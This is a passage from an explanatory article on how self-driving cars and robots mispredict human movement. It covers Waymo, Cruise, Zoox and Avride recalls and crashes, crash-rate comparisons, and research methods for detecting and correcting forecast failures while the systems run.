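Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph but gave no reason. Stopping distance is a likely one because it grows with the square of speed. Braking at a constant 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph. At low speed, it can avoid a crash after a wrong forecast that would cause one at high speed. Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the crash, resumed them two days later in areas with lower speeds and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

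### One model in every car

Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver may well judge correctly what another misjudged. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. The software in a Waymo car coming up behind mispredicted the pickup's motion, and the car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither crash caused injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, calls this arrangement exceptionally rare. That is probably right, but rarity gives less protection when every car that meets the arrangement is likely to fail in the same way.

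A Cruise car had made a related error behind an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. Its sensors first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus pulled out ahead. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow, although the bus was slowing. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the fault had arrived with a software release in January, and the company updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash. In this crash and the one with the pickup, the software mispredicted how a jointed or towed vehicle moves more than what a driver would decide, so both are weaker examples of the gap between models of people and what people do.

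A new predictor can also cause errors in a part of the system that worked before. Waymo's cars are designed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In September 2025, the company widely deployed software that changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the lights went off, because the software had wrongly classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reports 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The remedy changed the planner to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the way. Waymo finished installing it on 3,067 vehicles on 17 November 2025.

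The remedy's effectiveness is disputed. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over continued school-bus violations, most of which occurred after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). However, the later violations may have a different cause.

### Incidents with other causes

One violation in Austin, Texas, followed a human remote assistant's mistaken answer about what was in front of the car, and had little to do with predicting anyone's behaviour. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a question to the assistant, in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The NTSB's *Automated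 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car waiting in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) at first described her as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video and describes the SUV as stopped in the queue.

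There is no public evidence that the software detected the girl early and then predicted the wrong path for her. It is reasonable to ask whether the car should have driven more slowly beside a school at half past eight in the morning, in case there were children it could not see, but even a perfect forecast for every visible person would not answer that question. Both NTSB accounts are preliminary, and the agency had not determined the cause of either event when it released them in March 2026.

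Of the 2026 recalls, Avride's comes closest to a prediction failure. The company tests self-driving cars with a human operator on board, and its software could steer a car into the next lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there. NHTSA opened an investigation into such crashes in May (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) followed in August and covers 223 vehicles. The company attributes the problem to software that could carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This wording resembles Zoox's but refers to the car's own manoeuvres. Avride does not say that the software mispredicted another driver's behaviour, although that could have been part of the problem. Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, so they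 involved no prediction about people.

### How the crashes compare with human driving

The best crash data suggest that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers, and none of these cases shows that driverless cars are more dangerous. Waymo compared its record over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, with police-reported crashes in the same cities. It counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 percent less frequent. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

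| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The reductions are largest for crashes at intersections and with pedestrians, where a driver has to anticipate what other people will do. This suggests that poor predictions don't make Waymo's cars unusually dangerous there. The smallest reduction in the table is for rear-end crashes, including those where another driver hits the Waymo car.

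Waymo had an interest in the result, and some of its choices affect the figures. For instance, it raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32 percent that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two reductions differ partly because the studies cover different distances and may count different crashes.

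These rates apply to Waymo, not to Zoox, Avride or Uber's 2018 system. They also don't measure the reality gap. A car whose forecasts are often wrong can still have a low crash rate if it keeps enough distance, brakes well or meets drivers who make room for it. In the school-bus violations of 2025, for example, a changed predictor caused cars to break the law repeatedly but added no collisions to the figures.

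Researchers would need to compare each forecast with what the person then did to estimate how often forecasts fail, including the many occasions without an incident. Waymo's published data come from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, so they leave out harmless errors. Companies keep some of the missing evidence. Avride, for example, reviewed its lane changes using its records of near misses and of times when the software handed over control or the operator took it.

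## How can a machine notice that its model of a person is failing?

A machine that works near people can test its model of them while it runs, because it can check each forecast within about a second. One wrong forecast is weak evidence that the model is failing, so the machine needs a running score that falls as errors accumulate and recovers when they stop. The score must fall fast enough for the planner to use it.

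### From rationality to confidence

Fisac and colleagues get this score from a number that many goal-based models already contain. The score that these models give each action is its value, Q. In the drone's software, Q is minus the total distance the person would walk if they took that step and then went straight to the door. The Boltzmann model, which roboticists took over from economics and cognitive science, turns the values into probabilities:

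P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions a′, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) controls how strongly the values affect the choice. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the action with the highest value gets nearly all the probability.

Fisac and colleagues treat β as model confidence, a measure of how well the model explains what a person is doing at the moment. Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient and take a low value to mean that the person chooses badly. But someone who walks around spilled coffee is choosing well, and seems irrational only because the software has no record of the spill. Fisac and colleagues keep the same formula, but instead of fixing β in advance as a trait of people, they have the software estimate it from each person's behavior and allow it to change over time.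 Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, argues that people depart from the model's predictions mainly because of the model's limits, so the term "rationality" wrongly blames the person.

The estimate uses Bayes' rule. The software keeps a short list of possible values of β and a probability b(β) for each. When it sees the person take action a, it updates them all:

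new b(β) = P(a | β)·b(β) / Σ P(a | β′)·b(β′)

A value of β gains probability if it made the observed action more likely than the other values did. The list of candidate values has to be short for the update to run in real time. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and Bajcsy later found that five were enough to improve clearly on a fixed β. To predict the next few seconds, the software makes a forecast for each β and averages the forecasts, weighting each by b(β).

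### How fast the estimate moves

Suppose the list has only two values, 10 for high confidence and 0.05 for low, and they start out equally probable. Going straight has a Q of 0, and stepping left or right has a Q of −0.3, as if it added 0.3 metres to the walk. To keep the arithmetic simple, the Q values stay the same at every step.

With β at 10, exp(−3) is 0.050, so the model assigns a probability of 0.909 to straight and 0.045 to each side. This is almost the same as the clear-floor model's forecast in the earlier three-way example. With β at 0.05, exp(−0.015) is 0.985, so the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.337 for straight and 0.332 for each side.

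A step to the left is therefore about seven times as likely under low confidence as under high. One left step cuts the probability of high confidence from 50 percent to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.332), or 12 percent, and a second cuts it to 1.8 percent. Steps straight ahead raise the probability more slowly, because each is only 2.7 times as likely under high confidence as under low. After two left steps, it takes about four straight ones to return to 50 percent.

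| What the person has done | Probability of high confidence | Forecast: straight | Forecast: left | Forecast: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| One step left | 12% | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two steps left | 1.8% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two left, then four straight | 50% | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A robot's confidence in its model of a person falls faster than it recovers, which suits work near people. This follows from the probabilities, without an added safety rule. Confidence can rise only slightly when the person does something the model gave a probability of 0.909, but it drops sharply when they do something the model gave 0.045.

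The planner from the earlier example, with its 10 percent limit, would still send the drone past on the left if β were fixed at 10, but it rejects that path in every row of the table when it uses the averaged forecast.

### Letting old evidence fade

The plain update reacts too slowly when someone behaves predictably for a long time and then stops. After twenty straight steps, the odds in favour of high confidence are hundreds of millions to one. The person would then have to step left about ten times in a row to bring the odds back to even, and the drone may have hit the person by then.

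Fisac and colleagues avoid this by letting the belief drift a little between observations. Bajcsy gives the rule:

b before the next step = (1 − ε)·b after the last step + ε·b₀

Here b₀ is the software's initial belief, and ε is the probability that β has been redrawn since the last step because something the model leaves out has started or stopped mattering. Old observations therefore count for less than recent ones. If the sensors can no longer detect the person, the belief gradually returns to b₀.

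With ε set to 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, the probability of high confidence now levels off at about 97 percent however long the person walks straight. The first left step lowers it to 62 percent and the second to 18 percent, so two left steps have the effect that took ten without smoothing. The drawback is that warnings also lose their influence sooner. If the software starts from even odds and the person takes two left steps, three straight steps then make high confidence the more probable value again, compared with four without smoothing. The designer has to choose ε, and a larger value speeds up both effects.

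### More than one possible goal

A low estimate of β should mean that the model can't explain the person, not just that the software has guessed the wrong door. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate β and the goal together. The software keeps a probability for each combination of the two and updates them all with the same rule.

We can add a second known goal, off to the left, to the example. For someone heading there, a left step has a Q of 0, a straight step −0.3 and a right step −0.6. All four combinations of goal and β start equally probable. A single left step now raises the probability of high confidence from 50 to 60 percent, because a person walking confidently to the second goal would step left. If the next step is to the right, neither goal explains both steps, and the probability of high confidence drops to 1.9 percent.

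This works when the list of goals is short. When the unknown quantity is continuous or has too many possible values, the software can estimate it separately and update β as if that estimate were correct. The drone's software does this with walking speed, keeping a running average of recent measurements. Falling confidence is then also a useful sign that the estimate is out of date.

### The test with recorded walkers

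Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people, one walk per person in each of three settings. They replayed every walk while a simulated four-rotor drone flew to a target in the same space. For comparison, they ran the same planner with β fixed at 0.05 and at 10. They measured how close the drone came to the person horizontally and how long it took to reach its target.

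| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear floor, goal known to the software | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Same walk around a spill unknown to the software | Greater with estimated β than with either fixed value | Shorter with estimated β than with either fixed value |
| Walk to two known goals, then to an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with estimated β |

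The clear-floor case shows that estimating β does little harm when the model is right. The software's confidence in its forecast starts low but rises quickly as the person walks straight to the goal.

Near the spill, the drone with β fixed at 10 did not change course and came dangerously close to the person, as one would expect. More surprisingly, keeping confidence permanently low slowed the drone and still brought it closer to the person than estimating β did.

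One likely reason is that the planner applies its 1 percent limit on collision risk to each point of the path separately. A vague forecast spreads the person's probable position over a large area, so the probability at any one spot is low. If the forecast were spread evenly over the whole 3.66-metre-square room, the probability of the person being in a given 0.3-metre square would be only about 0.7 percent, and the planner would accept any path. (In practice it checks a somewhat larger area, to allow for the drone straying from its planned path.) The low-confidence drone also made large detours, which can lead towards the place the person is about to use.

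The test is a good demonstration, but it compares the estimate only with fixed values of β at opposite ends of the range. A moderate fixed value might have done nearly as well. The researchers also staged the spill and the unknown goal. They flew a real miniature quadcopter around a walking person, but reported no comparable measurements from those flights.

### What a low beta leaves unsaid

Low confidence can have different causes, and a machine can't distinguish them from β alone. In the two-value example, the probability of high confidence falls to 1.8 percent after two steps to the left, and also after one step to the left and one to the right. The person who takes two steps to the left may be going around something that is missing from the model's inputs. The person who steps both ways may be wandering about on the phone, and then even a much better model might not predict the next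 step. β therefore mixes the reality gap with the unavoidable unpredictability of behaviour.

This distinction matters less than it seems for the next few seconds of driving or flying, because in both cases the planner should not rely heavily on the forecast. It does matter to whoever has to repair the model, because a new input would help with the first person but probably not with the second.

A more serious limitation is that lowering β widens the forecast without moving it to the right place. For people near the spill in the earlier example, the gap between forecast and behaviour is about 1.3 nats with β fixed at 10 and 0.2 with β at 0.05, so lowering β removes most of it. The rest remains at any β, because most of those people went left, while left and right have the same Q and so always get the same probability. This means the forecast can't help a planner choose the safer side to pass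 on.

In Bajcsy's recorded example, when a walker turned to avoid the spill about six seconds into the walk, the predicted area grew much larger but still pointed towards the known goal. That is a sensible guess for someone making a short detour, but a poor one for someone who has turned around to go home. β is only meant to give the planner something reasonable to work with until a better model is available, and the spill test suggests that this can be enough to keep a slow drone out of the way.

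Timing is the hardest problem to address, because the estimate can change only after the person has done something unexpected. In the example with smoothing, the software gives a left step after a long straight walk a probability of about 7 percent, hardly more than the 4.5 percent it would give with full confidence. The protection comes only after the first sidestep. Fisac and colleagues reply that the update is very fast and that the drone replans continuously. But they model a person who walks at about 1 metre per second and a drone that flies at no more than 0.25. In the second it might take to see two steps, the person covers four times the distance the drone can, so the drone has to be far enough away before the person sidesteps.

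How useful it is to check forecasts against a person's behaviour depends on how much warning the behaviour gives. In the Tempe crash, a running check of Uber's forecasts against the woman's movement would probably have found several contradictions while the car could still have stopped, provided that the software kept her earlier positions. Zoox described a harder case, a car creeping out of a driveway. If the driver stops, the check would find no mismatch with the forecast until that moment.

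The Boltzmann model also treats each action as an independent random choice, which Bajcsy lists as a limitation of the method. Someone who walks around a puddle makes one decision and carries it out over several steps. The update counts each step as new evidence, so confidence may fall further than a single decision justifies. This is safer than too much confidence, but Bajcsy acknowledges that it can make the predictions excessively conservative. The thesis also applies the idea to models in which drivers respond to the robot's car.

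### Unfamiliar scenes and trained predictors

A neural network fitted directly to recorded paths has no Q or β. A machine can instead measure how far the network's forecasts were from the truth, but a five-second forecast takes five seconds to check in full. De Vita and colleagues avoid this delay by hiding the second half of the path that the sensors have just recorded and predicting it from the first half.

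The method adds a second output stage, a decoder, to an existing predictor. The predictor's encoder, which turns a past path and its surroundings into an internal summary, stays the same, so the ordinary forecasts don't change. The new decoder learns from the training data to forecast the second half of a path from a summary of the first half. Because the encoder takes paths of a certain length, the software stretches each half to that length by filling in points between the recorded ones.

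During driving, the software makes this forecast of the past and calculates its log loss on the real second half. The loss itself turns out to be a poor alarm. A winding path on a familiar road can be hard to predict, and a straight one in a strange city can be easy. De Vita and colleagues use the gradient of the loss instead:

S = ‖∇ₕ L‖

L is the loss, h is the set of numbers that enters the decoder's last layer, and the double bars stand for the length of the gradient. S measures how sharply the loss would change if h changed slightly. A large value means the network's internal picture of the scene would need a strong correction to fit what happened. Calculating S takes 3 to 4 milliseconds.

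The 71.0 percent mentioned earlier is an AUROC, the chance that an unfamiliar scene scores higher than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The result comes from a dataset called Shifts, whose test scenes include two cities and several kinds of weather that were absent from training. On this dataset, the loss alone reached 51.0 percent. Taking the gradient over all the network's parameters gave only 58.7 percent, so the choice of gradient matters too.

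An AUROC of 71 percent is still too low for a car to rely on. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes both followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of familiar scenes would catch only about 31 percent of unfamiliar ones.

The method did much better in a simulator, where De Vita and colleagues trained it on collision-free drives and tested it on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a collision. One second before impact, its AUROC was 96.1 percent at intersections, compared with 67.9 percent for the best alternative, and 95.8 percent at roundabouts, compared with 91.1 percent. When cars were merging, it reached 99.9 percent, but so did two simpler methods. The vehicles were simulated, though, and the second before a crash may look unusual in ways that driving in a city with different customs doesn't.

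In a third test, the team removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training part of another dataset, Argoverse, and checked whether the score could identify them. The reported AUROC was between 70 and 79 percent, but the unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The results also varied noticeably between training runs. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training did not converge properly after they had removed so many paths. This reversal is a problem for an alarm in a moving car, because its designers must decide in advance whether a high or a low score should trigger it.

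A predictor may forecast well in a new city where people drive much as they did in the old one, yet fail at a junction it has encountered many times. A score that measures how unfamiliar a scene is can justify general caution, but it doesn't identify which road user the car has misjudged.

### Errors that harm the plan

Many wrong forecasts do no harm. If the software predicts that a parked car will pull out and turn into a side street, but the car stays parked, the robot's route may be the same either way. A monitor that reacts to every such error will interrupt the robot constantly. In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues call for measures that separate harmless from hazardous errors and penalise the hazardous ones more.

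In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) use regret, an old idea from decision theory, to separate forecasting errors that change the robot's choice from those that don't. After a drive, their software uses what everyone else did to work out the best action the robot could have taken. Regret is the difference in quality between that action and the one the robot chose. If a wrong forecast led to the same choice as a correct one would have, the regret is zero.

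The traditional way to measure quality is the planner's own reward, a score that combines progress, comfort and the avoidance of collisions. Nakamura and colleagues found rewards hard to compare across situations. In one simulated scene, the robot's car expected a stopped truck to move off, changed lanes and collided. In another it swerved aggressively at an intersection to avoid traffic. The difference in reward was 11.4 for the collision and 11.7 for the swerve, which makes the swerve look slightly worse. They therefore use probabilities:

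regret = max over a of P(a | what people did) − P(chosen action | what people did)

For a planner with a reward, P again comes from the Boltzmann formula, now applied to the robot's actions, with the reward in place of β·Q. The collision then has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34, so the collision has the higher regret, as it should.

A difference of 11.4 in reward makes the chosen action about 90,000 times less probable than the best one. If the rewards enter the formula unscaled, the second term is practically zero in both scenes, and the regret is practically the probability of the best action. That probability is lower at the intersection because other manoeuvres were nearly as good. This makes the order of the two scenes less reassuring, because the measure mostly reflects how many good options the robot had. A robot that misses several good options can get a lower regret than one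 that misses the only good option.

Nakamura and colleagues ranked 96 simulated driving scenes by each version of regret and flagged the worst 20, and the two lists overlapped by 95 percent. The probability version's larger advantage is that it also works for planners that generate movements with a neural network and have no explicit reward. The team tried it on a small wheeled robot sharing a floor with a walking person. Regret was 0.307 when a wrong forecast led to a collision, 0.053 when a wrong forecast made no difference, and 0.078 when the forecast was right.

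The 20 worst scenes by displacement error overlapped by only 35 percent with the worst scenes by either version. One scene had a high displacement error because the predictor kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes, but this error had no bearing on what the robot's car should do.

Regret also helps in choosing useful training data. Retraining on the 20 highest-regret scenes of the 76 available reduced the penalty for collisions by 65 percent in similar scenes held back for testing. The penalty fell by 33 percent with 20 random scenes and by 89 percent with all 76. The held-back set contained only three high-regret scenes, so these percentages could easily change with more data.

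Regret can detect failures only in hindsight, because the software needs a record of what people did before it can calculate what the robot should have done. Nakamura and colleagues leave warnings during driving to future work. The calculation also assumes that people would have moved the same way if the robot had acted differently. A rule that flags the worst fifth of scenes will flag a fifth of them even if nothing went wrong, so a designer has to decide where real failures begin.

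*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that does run during driving. It compares how bad road users' predicted and actual movements are for the self-driving car, instead of comparing their paths. The planner already samples many possible paths for each nearby road user and scores how bad each would be, for example in lost distance or time before a collision. The detector keeps these scores, calculates the actual score at each moment, and raises an alarm if it is worse than nearly all the predicted ones. If a car that was expected to go straight turns into the self-driving car's lane, the alarm goes off, but it stays silent if the car turns away, because the score improves even though the forecast was just as wrong.

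Farid and colleagues can also limit false alarms without any test data. Suppose the detector has 59 predicted costs and goes off only when the actual cost is at least as high as all of them. The chance that it will flag a cost outside the worst 5 percent of the predicted range is then at most 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5 percent. The limits on false and missed alarms always add up to 100 percent, so the limit on missed alarms is about 95 percent, which is too high to be useful.

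The team tested the detector on 2,568 stretches of driving, in which people had marked by eye the prediction errors that mattered. Its AUROC was 94.6 percent, against 69.3 percent for an alarm that reacts to any improbable movement. At its best setting, it raised false alarms in 8.4 percent of harmless cases and missed 7.9 percent of harmful ones. Because only 3.5 percent of the cases were harmful, roughly seven in ten alarms would still be false. Out of 1,000 cases, the detector would catch about 32 of the 35 harmful ones and raise about 81 false alarms. In recordings of ordinary human driving without collisions, the alarm for improbable movements went off in 58.5 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent for the detector.

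The detector compares the actual cost with the predictor's range of expected costs, so it depends on that range being roughly right. When Nakamura and colleagues tried it on their 96 scenes, it flagged every one. They suspect that the simulated drivers behaved too differently from the recorded drivers in the training data. The flags were correct in a sense, since the predictor's errors were well above normal throughout. But flagging every scene doesn't show which errors are dangerous, and a robot would need that information under distribution shift, which is where this failure occurred.

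Picking out the errors that matter requires knowing what the robot's decision depends on. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this under ideal conditions, in a small grid world without people, where an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. They knew exactly which of the twelve quantities describing the world affected the right decision. Across 55 predictive models, success at the task had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the quantities that mattered. Two models whose total errors differed by 1 percent had success rates of 97 and 37 percent. The team reported a negative result when they instead estimated from a learned model which quantities mattered, as an engineer would have to do on a real street.

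## Can the model be corrected while it is in use?

A low β widens a forecast but doesn't move it to where the person is going. To move it, the software has to change the model itself, using what people nearby have just done. Some methods change a single number, and others change every parameter of a neural network. Larger changes can correct larger errors, but they need more evidence, and a car may have only a second or two before it must brake.

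### Correcting one number

Suppose a model assumes that everyone walks at 1.4 metres per second, and a man crosses the road at 0.8. The software measures his speed at each step and moves its estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards the measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + α·(measurement − old estimate)

After five steps, the initial error of 0.6 metres per second falls to 0.20 with α at 0.2 and to 0.02 with α at 0.5. A four-second forecast would then misplace him by 0.8 metres in the first case and 0.08 metres in the second.

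The larger fraction works less well when the measurements are noisy. If their errors are independent, the estimate eventually picks up α/(2 − α) of their variance, which is 11 percent when α is 0.2 and 33 percent when α is 0.5. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.10 metres per second with the smaller fraction and 0.17 with the larger, even if the man's pace is steady.

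A Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements, eases this trade-off by varying the fraction. It tracks the uncertainty of its estimate and uses a larger fraction when the uncertainty is large. If the initial uncertainty equals the measurement noise, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After five steps the error is 0.10 metres per second, and measurement noise contributes a variance to the estimate equal to 14 percent of the variance of a single measurement. The fractions would eventually shrink almost to zero, so designers usually add a little uncertainty at each step to allow for people changing pace.

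*AdaPTwin* (2026) describes a cruder version for a neural network that predicts vehicles' paths to manage their radio connections. At a new site the network learns quickly at first, and then its learning rate decays exponentially. If roadworks changed the traffic months later, the network would presumably adapt slowly.

### Choosing between finished predictors

A robot can also use several predictors and change only how much it relies on each. In *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors*, Tong, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained three networks, one each on driving in Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas, and added a predictor that follows written rules such as staying in lane. The software combines their forecasts into one weighted set of paths. After each step, it checks how well each predictor forecast the vehicle's actual position and shifts weight to the more accurate ones, much as it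 would shift probability between values of β.

The weight moved to the Boston network on driving data from Pittsburgh, a city missing from the training data, and the mixture had a lower average error than any single network. The weight moved to the rule-based predictor on recordings from Lyft, where all three networks did badly.

These adjustments suit a change of city better than a change in one person's behaviour. In a test with three changes of city, the software discounted old evidence by only 0.01 percent per step, so an observation from 10,000 steps earlier still kept 37 percent of its original weight. The weights can also favour the wrong predictor. In one test they favoured the rule-based predictor because it was usually accurate. Its average error was poor because it made very large errors when it guessed the wrong lane, and those are the errors a planner most needs to avoid.

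Averaging the predicted paths themselves, instead of keeping them separate, can produce a path that no driver would take. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports cases in which one network predicted that a vehicle would go straight, another predicted a turn, and the average ran between the two.

An older method can be used in a new place without first collecting evidence there. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a second network, a router, to choose between MTR's forecast and the constant-velocity rule in each scene. The router learned from forecasts made throughout MTR's training, including the bad early ones, so it had many examples of MTR failing. The team then moved the system between two driving datasets without retraining it. The table gives the minADE in metres.

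| | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR alone | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Router choosing between them | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The router did better than either predictor in both directions, so it had learned something about when each one works. On familiar data it was slightly worse than MTR alone. It can only choose between the two predictors' forecasts, and on Argoverse its error was still seven times that of an MTR trained there.

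MTR's error in this test is suspiciously large. When Feng and colleagues moved MTR from Waymo data to Argoverse 2, a later dataset, its error at the end of the path was 3.63 metres, including a penalty for low probability. In this test the error was 12.88 metres, even without the penalty. The two tests differ in several ways, but part of the larger error may come from how the data were prepared. A router tested on milder shifts would probably gain less.

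### Updating the last layer

If none of the stored predictors fits, the software has to change a network's own parameters. The last layer is the cheapest place to start. The rest of the network turns the scene into a set of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. Because this step is linear, a Kalman filter can update the weights in the same way as a walking speed:

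new w = old w + K·(what happened − Φ(x)·w)

Here Φ(x) stands for the features of scene x, w for the weights and Φ(x)·w for the prediction. Like α, K sets the step size, but separately for each weight.

Engineers first added updates of this kind, known as recursive least squares, to networks that had already finished training. *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone, 2022) reports that this helped networks adapt to the habits of individual road users but generally not to new places. The paper's method uses meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly. During training, the software works through a recorded path, updates the last layer after each step and scores the forecasts that follow. It then uses those scores to adjust the rest of the network, so that it produces features that need only a few corrections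 to the last layer. The network also estimates how random each movement is, and the filter makes a smaller correction when a forecast error could easily be due to chance.

Ivanovic and colleagues trained the model on one of five pedestrian recordings at a time and tested it on the other four. Across the 20 pairs of training and test recordings, the average displacement error was 0.59 metres, compared with 0.96 for the best earlier method. The same network without updates had an error of 0.63, so updating accounted for only 0.04 metres of the 0.37-metre improvement. In this test the updates could use only the eight recorded positions before each forecast. In another test, the model was trained on a street in Cyprus and tested at a hotel in Zurich, where the software followed people for longer. The team reports that updating then cut the median error by more than 90 percent in the time ordinary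 retraining took to cut it by 40 percent.

In a test on vehicles, the model was trained on the nuScenes dataset and then applied to Lyft's recordings. Its forecasts overshot at first, but they improved after half a second of new data and were close to the truth after one second. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute the overshoot to a difference in recording rate, since nuScenes records positions twice a second and Lyft ten times a second. So the model had mostly corrected for the recording rate, which is easier than learning how people in another city drive.

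### Training on what people have just done

Changing the deeper layers allows larger corrections, but training them on a handful of recent examples can damage what they learned before. *T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to limit the damage. Once the whole forecast period has passed and the sensors have recorded what actually happened, the software trains the network on two tasks. One is the usual forecasting task. In the other, the software hides parts of the paths and lanes and the network fills them in, which teaches it how movements and roads fit together in the new place.

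The second task matters most when every layer is updated. In a transfer from nuScenes to Lyft, the error without updates was 1.11 metres. Updating every layer on the forecasting task alone reduced it to 0.94, while updating only the output stage reduced it to 0.86. Updating every layer on both tasks gave the lowest error, 0.78.

The software also stores a small set of numbers for each road user. It starts with the average for that type of road user and adjusts the numbers while that road user is in view. When a model trained on another dataset, INTERACTION, was applied to Lyft, this reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.39 metres.

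Park and colleagues compared several methods on the same underlying network. The table gives the average minADE in metres over three transfers for each forecast length.

| | 3-second forecasts | 6-second forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.956 | 0.965 |
| Kalman filter on the last layer | 0.691 | 0.913 |
| Ivanovic and colleagues' method | 0.985 | 1.311 |
| T4P | 0.421 | 0.774 |

T4P reduced the error by 56 percent for short forecasts but by 20 percent for long ones. The software had far fewer chances to learn in the long-forecast scenes because they averaged 33 steps, while the short-forecast scenes averaged 200.

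The method from Ivanovic and colleagues did worse here than no updating at all. Fitting its special last layer made the network much worse before any updates were applied. The updates then more than halved the error for short forecasts, from 2.14 metres. A method that does well on the network its designers chose can therefore do badly on another. Navarro and colleagues add that researchers usually test each method on its own kind of shift, which makes the reported gains hard to compare.

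### Learning the habits of a place

A fixed camera can collect far more evidence about one place than a passing car can. *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (2025) uses such evidence to adapt a network without changing its parameters. The network receives a person's recent path and similar paths that other people took in the same scene, and has learned to use these examples in its forecast. Removing the examples undoes the adaptation, so adapting this way can't erase the network's earlier skills.

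An earlier method stores how people tend to move in a particular place as a small set of learned numbers, called a "latent corridor". *Adaptive Human Trajectory Prediction via Latent Corridors* (Thakkar, Mangalam and colleagues, 2023) uses a network that represents a person's past positions as heatmaps laid over the camera image. The corridor is an extra layer of the same size, which the software adds to each heatmap. The software builds this layer by multiplying one column of 288 numbers by one row of 480, so it has to learn only 768 numbers, less than 0.1 percent of the network's parameters. It can start learning after observing as few as two people for 30 seconds.

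The team trained the base network on simulated pedestrians and then adapted it to eleven real scenes. In each scene, the network learned from the first 80 percent of people to appear and then forecast the paths of the rest. Across the three sets of scenes, using the corridor alone cut the average error by only 2 to 3 percent. Retraining the output stage alone cut it by 5 to 8 percent, and doing both cut it by 15 to 27 percent.

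Some of this gain comes from learning the camera's viewpoint, since the unadapted network sometimes predicted that pedestrians would float into the air. But the method also learned real changes in behaviour. At a street corner in New Orleans, people used the crosswalks by day and cut diagonally across the junction at night, and the adapted forecasts followed both patterns. An operator could store one corridor for each pattern and switch between them at dusk.

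### When the evidence comes too late

A surprising action leaves little time to learn before the machine has to respond.

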